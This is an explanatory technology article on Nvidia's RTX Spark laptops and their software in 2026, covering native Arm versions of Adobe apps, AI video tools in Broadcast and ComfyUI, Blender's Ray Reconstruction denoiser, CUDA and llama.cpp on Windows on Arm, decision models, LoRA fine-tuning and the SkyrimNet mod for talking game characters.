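Photoshop had the faster Remove Tool and a native version of Camera Raw, which converts a camera's unprocessed sensor data into an editable picture. Camera Raw had previously needed translation, even though Photoshop itself was native. But the new engine, the main part of the redesign, was still a preview. Adobe demonstrated it at MAX with an interactive Gaussian blur and a filter that imitates light leaking into a film camera. Nvidia's November list did not include the oil and watercolour brushes.

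Illustrator and the page-layout program InDesign also had native versions, which Adobe had not mentioned in its May post.

### Plug-ins and missing features

Many professionals depend on plug-ins, small programs from other companies that add effects or tools. A plug-in runs inside Premiere and must be built for the same type of processor, so the native Arm version cannot load plug-ins compiled for Intel, according to Adobe's support page for Arm-based Windows. The page also lists gaps that Adobe expects to close in later versions, but fixing this one probably depends on each plug-in's developer.

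An editor could instead run a 25.x version of Premiere, which Windows translates to run on Arm processors. It might load the old plug-ins, but it would run more slowly than the native version, and Adobe didn't design or test those releases for Arm. Anyone with a project under way should check all its plug-ins before changing computers.

Premiere also lacks some of its own features on Arm-based Windows. It cannot read or write GoPro's CineForm format, export to Panasonic's P2 format, or make the packages that cinemas use for digital projection. Support for Avid's EUCON system, which connects mixing desks and other control panels, is due later. In Audition, audio hardware that relies on ASIO, a type of driver for recording with little delay, needs a version of the driver built for Arm. After Effects still lacks hardware-accelerated export for some formats. Adobe wrote much of this list for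 Snapdragon laptops but has given no indication that RTX Spark is exempt.

The two companies contradict each other about ProRes RAW, a format some professional cameras use to record unprocessed sensor data. Walker lists it among the formats with improved support in Premiere. Adobe says ProRes RAW works on Snapdragon machines but "is not supported on NVIDIA RTX Spark devices". Walker may have been describing Premiere on Nvidia hardware in general. Adobe's statement is more specific and was still in place in early December, so anyone who films in the format should try a clip on the laptop before buying it.

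## Broadcast, ComfyUI and Blender

Nvidia kept closer to its October schedule with these three programs than Adobe did with Photoshop. Broadcast 2.3 was out by 14 October, the ComfyUI features were available when Nvidia announced them, and Blender 5.3 followed in November. All three updates use neural networks to fill in parts of a picture that a camera, a video model or a renderer left out. This takes much less computation than producing the whole picture, but the networks sometimes fill in the wrong details. None of the updates requires RTX Spark.

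### Super resolution in Broadcast

Broadcast began as a way to remove noise, such as loud typing, from voice chats. In *NVIDIA Broadcast 2.3 Can Now Upscale Your Videos to 4K*, Schroth (2026) sees it becoming a general-purpose AI video tool. Version 2.3 adds super resolution and frame generation, both in beta, for live webcam video and recorded files.

Super resolution enlarges a picture, in this case to as much as 4K. A 1080p picture has about 2 million pixels and a 4K picture about 8 million, so the software has to estimate three pixels out of four. The traditional method averages neighbouring pixels, which makes edges soft. For super resolution, developers usually train a neural network on pairs of pictures, one sharp and the other a shrunken, compressed copy. They adjust the network until its enlargement of the copy comes close to the original. The network can then add edges and textures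 like those in its training pictures. Nvidia says its version also reduces noise, blur and compression damage.

The added detail is plausible but may not match the real scene. If a number plate is too small to read in the recording, the enlarged plate may look sharp but show the wrong number. Bliźniuk (2026), in *NVIDIA Broadcast z nowymi funkcjami. Od generowania klatek po lokalne AI*, writes that in good lighting the effect handles a soft webcam picture well without oversharpening it. In dim light, a webcam produces random speckle, which a network can easily mistake for texture.

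Most video-call services send 1080p at best, so 4K is more useful for streaming and recording than for meetings.

### Frame generation

Frame generation makes motion smoother by adding frames between the original ones. Broadcast doubles the frame rate of live webcam video to 60 frames per second, and it can double or quadruple the frame rate of a recorded file, for example from 30 to 120.

Hardware Compass' *NVIDIA GPU-gyorsított képkocka-interpoláció az FFmpeg-ben* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which software analyses two successive frames to create one between them. It estimates how far each part of the picture has moved, then shifts that part by a fraction of the distance. In the simplest case, where x₀ and x₁ are an object's positions in the two frames and t is the fraction of time that has passed:

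position in the new frame = x₀ + t × (x₁ − x₀)

If a hand moves from pixel 100 to pixel 140 between two frames, doubling the frame rate adds one frame with the hand at pixel 120. Quadrupling it adds three frames, with the hand at pixels 110, 120 and 130.

The estimate fails when the software matches the wrong parts of the two frames, as it may with fingers or a patterned shirt. A moving hand also uncovers background that is visible in only one of the frames, so the software has to estimate how much of it to show. These errors typically produce a shimmering outline, a warped edge or a finger that briefly appears twice. gen-ai.news' *Introducing Enhance Frame Rate* (2026), about a rival tool from the AI video company Runway, notes that complex motion and high resolution make the prediction harder.

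Live use also adds a delay, because the software needs the later frame before it can create the one in between. At 30 frames per second, the delay is at least 17 milliseconds plus the calculation time, which few people would notice in a video call.

### Recorded files and agents

Broadcast previously worked only on live audio and video. The new File Processor Mode applies its effects to recordings, and Bliźniuk reports that some effects give better quality this way. A live effect has at most 33 milliseconds to process each frame of 30-frame-per-second video, but there is no such limit when processing a recording.

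The mode accepts MP4, M4A, MP3 and WAV files, with video in 8-bit H.264 and AAC sound in at most two channels. Many phones record in the newer HEVC format, so their owners would have to convert those videos first. The Studio Voice effect for speech now has four tone settings: Default, Bright, Full and Warm.

Broadcast also now has an MCP server that lets an agent read and change settings and submit files for processing. A user could, for example, ask Hermes to clean up the sound in a folder of lecture recordings overnight. Bliźniuk points out that the processing stays on the user's PC, though an agent with a cloud model would still send out details such as file names.

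The app runs on Windows 10 and 11, including the Arm versions, and needs 8 GB of memory. It supports RTX Spark and graphics cards from the GeForce RTX 2060 (2019) onwards. Super resolution requires at least an RTX 3060, and frame generation requires an RTX 40 series card or newer. For recorded files, owners of RTX 30 cards can instead use FFmpeg, a free video converter. According to Hardware Compass, FFmpeg's development version gained an Nvidia frame-generation filter on 29 August that supports those cards.

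### From a prompt to a finished video in ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a free program for making images and video with AI models on the user's computer. The user connects boxes, called nodes, into a workflow. Each node does one job, such as loading a model, reading the prompt or saving a file. Large workflows can look like wiring diagrams. Fukuyama's *NVIDIA and ComfyUI Streamline Local AI Video Generation for Game Developers* presents App View, a simplified interface for people new to the program.

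Suppose someone wants a ten-second shot of a lighthouse in a storm. Nvidia's video guide for ComfyUI covers the route from a text prompt to a 4K clip, and Walker adds frame generation and conversion to high dynamic range (HDR). A complete workflow could look like this:

| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the prompt into a still picture | Image model, such as FLUX.2 Klein | One keyframe |
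| Animate the picture | Video model, such as LTX-2.3 | 300 frames at 1080p, 30 per second |
| Enlarge the frames | RTX Video Super Resolution | 300 frames at 4K |
| Add frames | RTX Video Frame Generation | About 600 frames at 4K, 60 per second |
| Convert to HDR | RTX Video HDR | The same frames with a wider range of brightness |
| Save | ComfyUI | A file ready for colour grading |

The image and video models usually start from random noise and remove it over several passes, guided by the prompt. The keyframe comes first because a still picture is quick to make. If the lighthouse is in the wrong place, the user can change the prompt before generating the video.

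A second of 4K video at 60 frames per second has eight times as many pixels as a second of 1080p at 30, so the video model generates only one pixel in eight, and the two faster tools generate the rest in the second step. Nvidia (2026) says frame generation doubles or quadruples the frame rate, so a clip has to start at 30 or 15 frames per second to end at 60. A clip at 24, the standard rate for cinema, would come out at 48 or 96.

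### Time and memory saved

Walker gives no timings for frame generation or HDR conversion. Nvidia's published figures for ComfyUI cover other parts of the workflow, and most date from March, before RTX Spark existed as a product.

According to AI Spectrum India, models in the 4-bit NVFP4 format run up to 2.5 times as fast on GeForce RTX 50 cards and use 60% less graphics memory. For FP8, an 8-bit format, the figures are 1.7 times and 40%. The baseline is presumably 16-bit versions of the same models. With NVFP4, a workflow that needed 30 GB would fit in 12 GB, which determines whether it can run on a 32 GB RTX Spark laptop. RTX Spark's graphics processor is from the same generation, so it should gain proportionally about as much. A thin laptop will still be slower than a desktop card that draws several times as much power.

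Nvidia reports a 2.1x speed-up from new NVFP4 and FP8 versions of LTX-2.3 but does not name the computer used. These versions are also distilled, and distilled models usually need fewer passes to remove the noise, so some of the gain may not come from the number format.

The largest claim is that super resolution runs up to 30 times as fast as other methods. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Brings RTX-Acceleration To ComfyUI For Faster AI Video Gen* says that most artists make small, quick previews and enlarge them later, and that existing upscalers take minutes to bring a ten-second clip to 4K. If an upscaler took three minutes, a tool 30 times as fast would take six seconds. The time saved depends heavily on the artist's previous upscaler, since simple ones were already faster than that.

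### What HDR conversion adds

Ordinary video stores each colour in 8 bits, or 256 levels, and treats everything above a certain brightness as the same white, so a lamp and the white shirt beside it can have identical values. HDR video has room for much brighter highlights. In *Should You Use Nvidia RTX Video HDR, Super Resolution, Or Both?*, Leroux (2026) explains that Nvidia's tool converts ordinary video to HDR10, a common format with 10 bits per colour, or 1,024 levels.

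To do this, a network has to infer from the rest of the picture that the lamp should be brighter than the shirt. It can get this wrong and make the shirt glow. Stretching 256 levels over a larger range can also turn a smooth evening sky into visible bands. Walker recommends the conversion as preparation for colour grading, in which an editor adjusts brightness and colour by hand. The conversion gives the editor more room to make adjustments, but if the lamp was a plain white patch in the original clip, the converted clip has no real detail there to recover.

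Generated video also causes trouble for the other tools because it already contains mistakes. Diagne (2026) writes in *FLUX Video Upscale* that general-purpose upscalers can miss smudged faces and grid patterns on water and grass. Diagne's company, Black Forest Labs, sells a competing upscaler and has an interest in pointing this out, but the limitation is real. An upscaler that treats a smudged face as part of the scene will enlarge the smudge without fixing it, and frame generation will then spread the fault over twice as many frames.

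Nvidia offers its RTX Video tools in ComfyUI to owners of its RTX graphics cards as well. Frame generation in ComfyUI may need an RTX 40 card or newer, as it does in Broadcast.

### Why Blender's preview is noisy

Blender, the 3D program in which Coggan tried out an agent, can draw realistic scenes with Cycles, a renderer that uses path tracing. For each pixel, Cycles traces many light paths backwards from the camera, bouncing each one off surfaces in partly random directions. It then averages the light gathered along these paths to get the pixel's colour.

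With few paths, the average is unreliable. Suppose one path in ten from a shaded wall reaches a lamp, so each pixel on the wall should have a brightness of 0.1. If Cycles follows only four paths per pixel, about 66% of the pixels (0.9⁴) come out black because all four paths miss the lamp. In every other pixel, at least one of the four paths reaches the lamp, so the pixel is at least two and a half times too bright, and the smooth grey wall looks like television static.

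More paths reduce the noise, but slowly:

typical error ∝ 1 ÷ √(number of paths)

Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many paths, in this case 400 per pixel. The computer can trace them overnight for a final render, but the viewport, the window where the artist builds the scene, has to respond at once. Each time the artist moves a chair, the paths already traced no longer fit the scene, and Cycles has to start again from a noisy image.

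### How Ray Reconstruction replaces the denoiser

A denoiser is designed to recover the smooth wall from the static. Programmers write rules for how conventional, hand-tuned denoisers blend each pixel with its neighbours. Nvidia says that too much blending removes fine detail, while too little leaves blotchy lighting. If the software then enlarges the picture, the missing detail makes the result worse.

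Ray Reconstruction is part of DLSS, Nvidia's family of AI graphics techniques for games. It combines noise removal and super resolution in one neural network. Nvidia says the network analyses data from the renderer both within each frame and across frames. In games, this data typically includes each surface's distance, the direction it faces, its colour without lighting, and how far it has moved since the previous frame. The network can therefore detect an edge between two surfaces even where the lighting is too noisy to show it.

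The movement data lets the network reuse earlier frames. If it can follow a point on the wall through 16 frames of four paths each, it has 64 paths for that point, and the typical error falls to a quarter of what it would be with one frame. Version 4.5, the one in Blender, has 20% more parameters than its predecessor but runs at a similar speed, and Nvidia trained it on more data.

Nvidia contrasts the new denoiser with hand-tuned ones, which overstates the change for Blender users because Cycles already had OptiX, an Nvidia denoiser that uses a neural network. The new denoiser makes much more use of earlier frames than OptiX does, and it also enlarges the picture.

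### Moving objects in a scene

Without a good denoiser, the preview breaks up into speckle when an artist drags a lamp across a room, and the artist has to stop and wait for it to clear before judging the shadows. Ray Reconstruction should keep the preview readable during the drag, so the artist can stop the lamp when the shadow looks right. Digital Production's *NVIDIA brings DLSS denoising to Blender 5.3* (2026) argues that much of the time artists lose to rendering is spent waiting for previews to clear, and much less on final frames.

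Walker promises "near-final-quality" lighting, reflections and materials in real time but gives no frame rates. People who have seen Nvidia's own demonstrations have reported favourably. After one in August 2025, a viewer wrote that moving around felt as smooth as in EEVEE, Blender's faster but less accurate renderer. Einarsson saw the feature in September and, in *NVIDIA's RTX Spark showcase at IFA showed me a first-hand example* (2026), considered it a win for creative flow. Nobody appears to have published timings from an RTX Spark laptop.

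The feature applies only to the viewport, so final renders will probably take as long as before. Artists should still make a test render before approving a scene because the preview is partly an estimate.

### Ghosting and other errors

The most common fault is ghosting, where reusing old frames can briefly leave traces of a moving object in its former place. Creative Bloq noticed this in an early demonstration but found it more tolerable than a slow viewport.

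Blender may be a harder case than a game. The movement data describes how surfaces move, so it does not show when the artist dims a lamp or changes the lamp's colour. The network has to detect that the old light on a wall is out of date, or the preview will lag behind the change. Digital Production also advises testing animated textures, fast camera moves, thin objects, foliage and glass. Thin twigs are difficult because a low-resolution picture may miss them in one frame and catch them in the next, which makes them flicker.

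80 Level's *Blender 5.1 Beta Tested With DLSS Denoising* reports that the artist Blake Propst tried an experimental version on an RTX 3090 in February 2026 and found many bugs and visual faults. Blender's developers had nine more months to work on it, so that test is weak evidence of how well the finished feature works.

### The November release

Ray Reconstruction arrived in November, as Nvidia had promised. Beier's *Blender 5.3* (2026) gives the release date as 10 November and lists the feature among the main additions. The same version added support for RTX Spark, according to Slashdot's *Blender 5.3 Released With Nvidia DLSS 4.5 Ray Reconstruction, Vulkan Default* (2026).

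Ray Reconstruction works on all GeForce RTX cards, including the first ones from 2018, but not on AMD, Intel or Apple graphics processors. It needs Nvidia's latest driver. RTX Spark's advantage is memory. Walker says the desktops can render scenes of more than 90 GB in real time, while the GeForce card with the most memory, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. If a scene fits in a card's memory, a fast desktop card should give a smoother preview than RTX Spark.

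Blender 5.3 draws its interface and ordinary viewport through Vulkan, a newer graphics system, on Linux and most Windows PCs. RTX Spark owners also miss this improvement for now because their PCs run Windows on Arm. *Blender 5.3 Released With Vulkan Rendering Enabled by Default* (Whittaker, 2026) cites tests by Blender's developers in which one scene ran at 282 frames per second with Vulkan and 193 with the older OpenGL. The developers used a Linux workstation with a professional Nvidia card, and some other scenes showed little or no gain. The change does not affect Cycles, which uses Nvidia's own software for its calculations.

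## CUDA, PyTorch and llama.cpp on Arm-based Windows

Blender's missing Vulkan support is a small example of a wider problem for RTX Spark. Its Arm processor cannot run x86, the instruction set used by Intel and AMD processors, so existing Windows programs need a native Arm version or a translator. Nvidia said in June that RTX Spark could run all Windows 11 applications, but that depends on the translator, which works poorly with some developer tools.

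### How Windows translates a program

Prism, the Windows translator, translates short blocks of x86 instructions into Arm instructions as the program runs. It keeps each translation, so a loop that repeats a million times needs translating only once. When the program calls Windows to open a file or draw a window, the call mostly runs native code and loses little speed.

The program's own code runs more slowly because one x86 instruction may need several Arm instructions. x86 processors also give stronger guarantees than Arm processors about the order in which other cores see changes to memory, so Prism has to add instructions to preserve that order. It also has to keep translating when a program generates new code as it runs, as web browsers do for JavaScript. For ordinary applications, the slowdown can be modest. For example, Nvidia says Illustrator is up to 30% faster in its native version.

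Prism cannot translate drivers, which run in the Windows kernel. A VPN program or audio interface with an x86 driver will not work until its maker supplies an Arm driver. Native Arm programs also cannot load x86 plug-ins, as Premiere users have found.

Nvidia's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* gives developers three options. They can run a program through the translator, rebuild it entirely for Arm, or use ARM64EC, a format that lets native and translated code work together in one program. With ARM64EC, a developer can rebuild the slow parts for Arm and keep an x86 library that nobody has ported. Nvidia recommends starting with translation and porting only where speed or the platform requires it.

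### CUDA, Python and PyTorch

CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics processors, and most AI software depends on it. In a CUDA program, the main processor loads data and issues commands, while the graphics processor runs small routines called kernels. The kernels do not depend on the type of main processor, so a developer moving to RTX Spark mostly has to rebuild the code that runs on the main processor. CUDA Toolkit 13.4 can do this on an Arm, Intel or AMD PC. Nvidia also had to supply Arm versions of its driver and libraries, which number more than 400 according to Nvidia's *Local AI*.

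Python scripts are plain text and need no porting, but many Python packages contain compiled code. If a package has no Arm version for Windows, the installer tries to build one from source, which often fails on a PC without the right compilers.

PyTorch, the standard Python package for building and training neural networks, took several years to reach this point. Linaro's *PyTorch on Windows on Arm64* describes a version for the main processor only, which was under review in August 2024. Until spring 2025, developers had to compile PyTorch themselves, according to Neowin's *Microsoft brings native PyTorch Arm support to Windows devices*. Microsoft announced ready-made versions that April in *PyTorch Arm native builds now available for Windows* (2025). It recommended them for small-scale training, but still advised installing two compilers for packages that lacked Arm versions.

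The version for RTX Spark adds support for the graphics processor. Nvidia listed PyTorch as available on 13 October, but the installation command fetches nightly builds (automatic snapshots of unfinished code) from Nvidia's server. A company that needs a stable version for its product may prefer to wait.

Developers can avoid many of these gaps with the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux in a virtual machine inside Windows. WSL uses Linux software for Arm, which was already more complete because the DGX Spark and Nvidia's Arm servers run Linux.

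| Tool | Directly in Windows | In the Linux subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA and its libraries | Yes, from Toolkit 13.4 | Yes |
| Python | Yes, but some packages lack Arm versions | Yes |
| PyTorch | Yes, as preview builds | Yes |
| llama.cpp and Ollama | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Yes, in its command-line version |
| Pi | Yes | Yes |

Some developers still choose Linux for everything. Vostokov's *Local AI on RTX Spark Laptops* (2026) contains 251 exercises in running models, training and CUDA programming, all inside WSL. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Local AI Gets Up to 1.9x Faster* reports that the OpenClaw Windows app can set up WSL, so even an agent with a Windows installer may depend on it.

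Nvidia also called GitHub Copilot and Pi "optimized for RTX Spark" but gave no speeds. The model does most of the computing, so a faster model server probably matters more than any change to the agent programs.

### llama.cpp on Windows

llama.cpp loads models from GGUF files, which hold the parameters and the settings needed to run them. For most of its history it was a set of command-line programs, and beginners usually met it inside Ollama or LM Studio. Nvidia's October list promised a Windows app. Users can also install llama.cpp with one command in WinGet, the Windows package manager, and then open a chat page in a browser.

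Microsoft is building llama.cpp into Windows as well. *AI Development on Windows* (Tarnouskaya, 2026) announced experimental support for GGUF files in Windows ML, Microsoft's framework for running models inside applications. A developer can load a new model with a few lines of code instead of shipping a separate server. Windows ML also works with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm chips, so the developer doesn't need a different application for RTX Spark.

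### Decision models

Agents often need only a short answer, such as which tool to use next. An ordinary language model writes that answer token by token, and it may name a tool that does not exist or add an explanation that the agent's software cannot read. Papp (2026), in *A New Type Of LLM On The Block*, notes that people commonly use language models for ratings and classifications of this kind.

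A decision model is a small language model trained to choose among options. k33g (2026), in *One day, one feature*, lists three types of question it can answer:

- `choice`: which option on a list fits best
- `noul`: how probable a statement is
- `score`: which level on a scale applies.

Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who was charged twice for a subscription and wants a refund that day. The software has to decide which team should take the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. A decision model can answer all three questions in one request, with a probability for each option.

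Models typically compute a score z for each option and convert the scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = e^(z of option i) ÷ (sum of e^z over all options)

If billing scores 3 and two other teams score 0 each, billing gets 91% and the others get 4.5% each. The model can assign probability only to the listed teams.

A decision model is also fast because it can finish once it has processed the question, while an ordinary model has to read its weights from memory for each token it writes. An 8B model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, which RTX Spark needs about 15 milliseconds to read, so a 30-token answer would take at least 440 milliseconds. Ollama (2026) reports that Nimble, a 9B model, averaged 91 milliseconds per decision when playing Pac-Man on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip.

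Agents can use such models to choose between a local and a cloud model, check a command before running it, or rank search results. k33g's agent program, Mini Me, can run one before each turn to select skills and tools. This could save context, because the main model would not need a description of every tool.

*A model that cannot say the wrong word* (Gubsky, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. Gubsky's software, Loomcycle, had used an ordinary model to rank passages by relevance, but the model occasionally cited a passage that was not on the list. Switching to a decision model raised the share of relevant passages that reached the top five from 58.8% to 74.0% on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. Ranking also took about a third of the time.

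The title is overstated, since a decision model can still choose the wrong option and, like any other language model, can be influenced by a misleading email. Gubsky also warns that probabilities from separate requests are not comparable. Before letting an agent delete files whenever the model assigns that option a 90% probability, a developer should test how often the model is right at that level.

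Support for decision models spread quickly. Ollama added them on 29 September, and on 8 October Gubsky knew of no other program that could serve them. Nvidia announced llama.cpp support five days later, and k33g listed both programs on 24 October. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December* (2026) says that Nvidia's own model, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, will classify documents, choose models and tools, and pass hard requests to a larger model or a person. Developers will be able to train it further on data from their own work.

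### The speed gains of 2026

Nvidia announced several large speed-ups for llama.cpp and vLLM, another model server, during the year. It measured most of them on other hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| May | 2x in llama.cpp and vLLM with multi-token prediction | Announced for RTX PCs and DGX Spark |
| August | Qwen3.8 27B at 131 tokens per second in llama.cpp | GeForce RTX 5090 |
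| September | Up to 1.9x in llama.cpp | GeForce RTX 5090 |
| September | 1.2x in vLLM | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card |
| September | Up to 1.4x in vLLM | DGX Spark cluster |

Multi-token prediction is a form of the guess-and-check method that Bolt 74B uses, but the guesses come from a small component added to the model itself. In the August test, Nvidia set Qwen3.8 27B to guess up to three tokens at a time. Nvidia's technical report on Bolt 74B gives 28 tokens per second for Qwen3.8 27B on an RTX Spark laptop, about a fifth of the speed on the RTX 5090.

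Other gains come from reducing delays between kernels. Generating one token may require running hundreds of kernels, each with a short start-up delay. Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one, and CUDA graphs record the whole sequence so the main processor can start it with a single command. Tarnouskaya credits Microsoft, Nvidia and other contributors with both improvements in llama.cpp.

These savings should help RTX Spark less than a fast graphics card. An RTX 5090 can read Qwen3.8 27B's 13.5 GB in about 7.5 milliseconds, so removing two milliseconds of delay per token would cut the time per token from 9.5 to 7.5 milliseconds and raise the speed by 27%. RTX Spark needs about 49.5 milliseconds to read the model, so the same saving would raise its speed by only 4%. Guessing several tokens at once helps both machines because they read the model fewer times. Nvidia's work on using two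 graphics processors together doesn't help a laptop that has one.

Test results also depend on prompt length. Nvidia's spring comparison of an RTX 5090 with a Mac used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. A coding agent may have 50,000 tokens in its context, and the time spent processing the prompt can then matter more than the speed of generating the answer.

### From installation to a fine-tuned model

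Suppose a programmer with a 32 GB laptop wants Bolt 74B to work on a project through Pi, and a small model to sort the project's bug reports. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*, the download page for the smaller Bolt model, gives the command for installing llama.cpp on Windows:

`winget install llama.cpp`

The next command downloads Bolt 74B and starts a server with a 128K context. MODEL stands for the model's full name, which Unsloth gives on its download page for Bolt 74B:

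`llama serve -hf MODEL:UD-IQ1_M -c 131072`

The ending `UD-IQ1_M` selects Unsloth's smaller version, with some experts at 1 bit. With 64 GB, the 2-bit version would be a better choice.

The programmer then enters the server's local address and the model's name in Pi's settings. llama.cpp accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its cloud models, so most coding agents can connect to it. To fix a failing test, for example, Pi might run the test and then open the file named in the error message.

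To sort the bug reports, the programmer closes the server and fine-tunes an ordinary 4B model on a few thousand that people have already sorted. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. The model therefore needs about 64 GB, twice the laptop's memory.

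Unsloth, the company's free training software, supports LoRA, a method that needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A matrix with 2,560 rows and columns has 6.6 million parameters, while two added matrices with a width of 16 have 16 × (2,560 + 2,560) = 81,920 in total. The software can then store the original parameters at 4 bits each.

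| Step | Where it runs | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|
| Serve Bolt 74B with a 128K context | Windows | 22 GB |
| Run Pi and a code editor | Windows | 1 to 2 GB |
| Fine-tune the 4B model with LoRA at 4 bits | Linux subsystem | 5 to 8 GB |
| Merge the added matrices into the model at 16 bits | Linux subsystem | 8 GB or more |
| Serve the result at about 4 bits | Windows | 3 GB |

These are estimates, and long training examples would raise the fine-tuning figure. The last step also requires converting the model to GGUF. Nvidia recommends a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M for llama.cpp, and NVFP4 for PyTorch and vLLM.

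Fine-tuning larger models soon requires a laptop with more memory. Nvidia suggests fine-tuning its Nemotron 3 Nano with Unsloth. Only 3.6 billion of that model's 32 billion parameters are active, but all of them must be in memory during training. The parameters alone take up 16 GB at 4 bits or 64 GB at 16 bits. Nvidia says the DGX Spark can fine-tune models of up to 70B. A 128 GB RTX Spark machine has the same amount of memory, but Windows uses some of it.

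### Faults and missing pieces

Nvidia's *RTX Spark Developer Preview*, from July, predates the laptops but has the best list of faults. The most serious one affected people building PyTorch. PyTorch's automated build and test jobs could make the graphics processor stop responding, and the PC then froze or restarted. The screen could also go blank for about two minutes during driver installation, and Nvidia's AI assistant for its Nsight debugging tools was unavailable.

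CUDA was also slow at copying data from ordinary memory. Windows may move that memory to the drive at any time, so the driver generally copies the data to a fixed area first. Nvidia advised programmers to reserve fixed, or page-locked, memory themselves. Even with unified memory, older CUDA programs still copy data unless somebody rewrites them.

In October, Nvidia declared the tools ready, but it does not appear to have published a list of the faults it fixed. Developers who build PyTorch from source should test whether the laptop can do this before relying on it.

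A more common complaint after launch was how much owners had to set up. TWiT's *Local AI on RTX Spark* (2026) describes Paul Thurrott's tests on an Asus ProArt P16. The machines come with few AI features switched on. Owners have to choose an assistant and a model, though the assistant usually includes the software that runs the model. Hermes' one-click installation removes most of this work, but only for buyers who know about it.

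### Linux without Windows

The experimental Linux versions of 1 December let owners run their PCs without Windows. WSL shares the PC's memory with Windows, while a separate Linux installation can use nearly all of it for the model. With this setup, owners can also follow the guides Nvidia wrote for the DGX Spark, including those for llama.cpp, ComfyUI and fine-tuning with Unsloth.

Delgado warns that compatibility may vary by device and task. Omarchy initially worked only on Asus and Dell machines, and Ubuntu has its own list of supported models. Before installing either, owners have to update the laptop's firmware through Windows Update, and Asus owners also need updates from the MyASUS app. Owners then install Linux from a USB drive and can keep Windows alongside it. Keeping Windows seems wise for now, since Photoshop and Premiere have no Linux versions and the Linux support is only a few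 days old.

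## Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B and the characters of Skyrim

llama.cpp can also run the model behind a game character. To show off its small conversational model, Bolt E4B, Nvidia chose Skyrim, a fantasy role-playing game from 2011. The game's non-player characters (NPCs) speak lines that actors recorded in advance, and people who have played for hundreds of hours know many of them by heart. SkyrimNet is a modification, or mod, that lets the characters hold unscripted conversations, remember them and act on them.

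A developer called MinLL publishes SkyrimNet on GitHub, and SourcePulse's *SkyrimNet-GamePlugin* describes a small community that contributes code, designs and testing. Neither Nvidia nor Bethesda, the game's publisher, makes SkyrimNet. SkyrimNet (2025) released a beta in July 2025, long before Nvidia's announcement. Players can choose among many companies' language models, and Nvidia has added one more. Bethesda offers tools for modifying Skyrim but does not appear to be involved in SkyrimNet or in Nvidia's plans for it.

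Rezende (2026), in *NVIDIA Reforça Ecossistema RTX Spark com IA Local e Integração em SkyrimNET*, writes that the SkyrimNet mod gives characters a memory, a voice and the ability to generate quests in real time. But in August 2025, SkyrimNet still listed a "Dynamic Quest System" as a plan. Mod authors can let a character start an already scripted quest, but SourcePulse notes that unscripted conversation does not connect to the game's own quest dialogue. Characters may therefore describe problems, such as bandit attacks, that do not exist in the game.

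### A conversation with a blacksmith

Suppose a player walks into a smithy, asks aloud for a steel sword and says they can pay this time. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribes the request. It can run on the player's own graphics processor. Players without a microphone can type instead.

SkyrimNet then collects the facts of the scene. It loads into the game's process, so it can read the location, time of day and recent events directly from Skyrim's memory. Some other AI mods have to copy this information to a separate program first.

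Next comes a search of the blacksmith's memories. Each character has a private store, so the innkeeper does not know what the blacksmith heard. The software represents each memory as a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It looks for memories close to the player's request, but also gives weight to their importance and lets old ones fade. A simple score of this kind, with T setting how fast memories fade, would be:

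score = similarity × importance × e^(−age ÷ T)

If T is 30 days, the theft of a dagger ten days ago, with a similarity of 0.6 and an importance of 0.9, scores 0.39. Yesterday's chat about the weather, with a similarity of 0.3 and an importance of 0.1, scores 0.03, so only the theft goes into the prompt. SkyrimNet's actual formula may differ.

The prompt also contains the blacksmith's biography, the recent conversation and a list of available actions. The model might write that the blacksmith remembers the dagger and wants the gold first, then request the action that takes payment. SkyrimNet's *Custom Action System* can turn any function in Papyrus, Skyrim's scripting language, into such an action. The mod author fills in a form with a description, the function and its inputs, the conditions for using it, and some advanced options. If the conditions make the "hand over sword" action available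 only after payment, the player can't talk the blacksmith into giving the sword away.

A speech model starts converting the reply to speech while the language model is still generating the rest, and the character's face moves in time with the words. SkyrimNet can then store the exchange as a new memory.

The mod can also use a vision model to describe what is on the screen so that characters can comment on it. Game events can prompt a character to speak first, and bards can perform new songs with music from the online service Suno.

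SkyrimNet's advertised claim to need no external servers is true only of the mod's own code. SourcePulse's list of requirements for the mod includes an access key for OpenRouter, an online marketplace for language models, or for a compatible service. Someone who wants a local model still has to run a server such as llama.cpp alongside the game.

### Google's model with Nvidia's training

Nvidia made Bolt E4B by further training Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The E stands for "effective" because the model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, but also has large lookup tables that software can keep outside a graphics card's memory. Nvidia aims for the model to use about 4 GB of memory, compared with 22 GB for the weights of Bolt 74B. On RTX Spark, the tables share unified memory with everything else, so the total may be somewhat higher.

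The context window is 64K (65,536) tokens. A developer can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off for each request and limit its length. The model also has a conversational mode for short spoken replies. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), this mode adds an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the conversation. The instruction is to answer concisely and without much formatting. A mod author could write a similar instruction for any model.

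Nvidia also reordered the model's messages so that spoken text comes before tool calls. The blacksmith can say "Let me see what I have" while the software checks the recipes, which hides part of the wait.

### Tool use and staying in character

Nvidia trained the model entirely by reinforcement learning. The exercises covered tool use, following instructions, producing text in a required format, and general conversation. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. Software could check some of them automatically, for instance by testing whether the output had the required structure, while another language model judged the conversations. In the usual form of this method, training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

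advantage = reward − average reward of the eight answers

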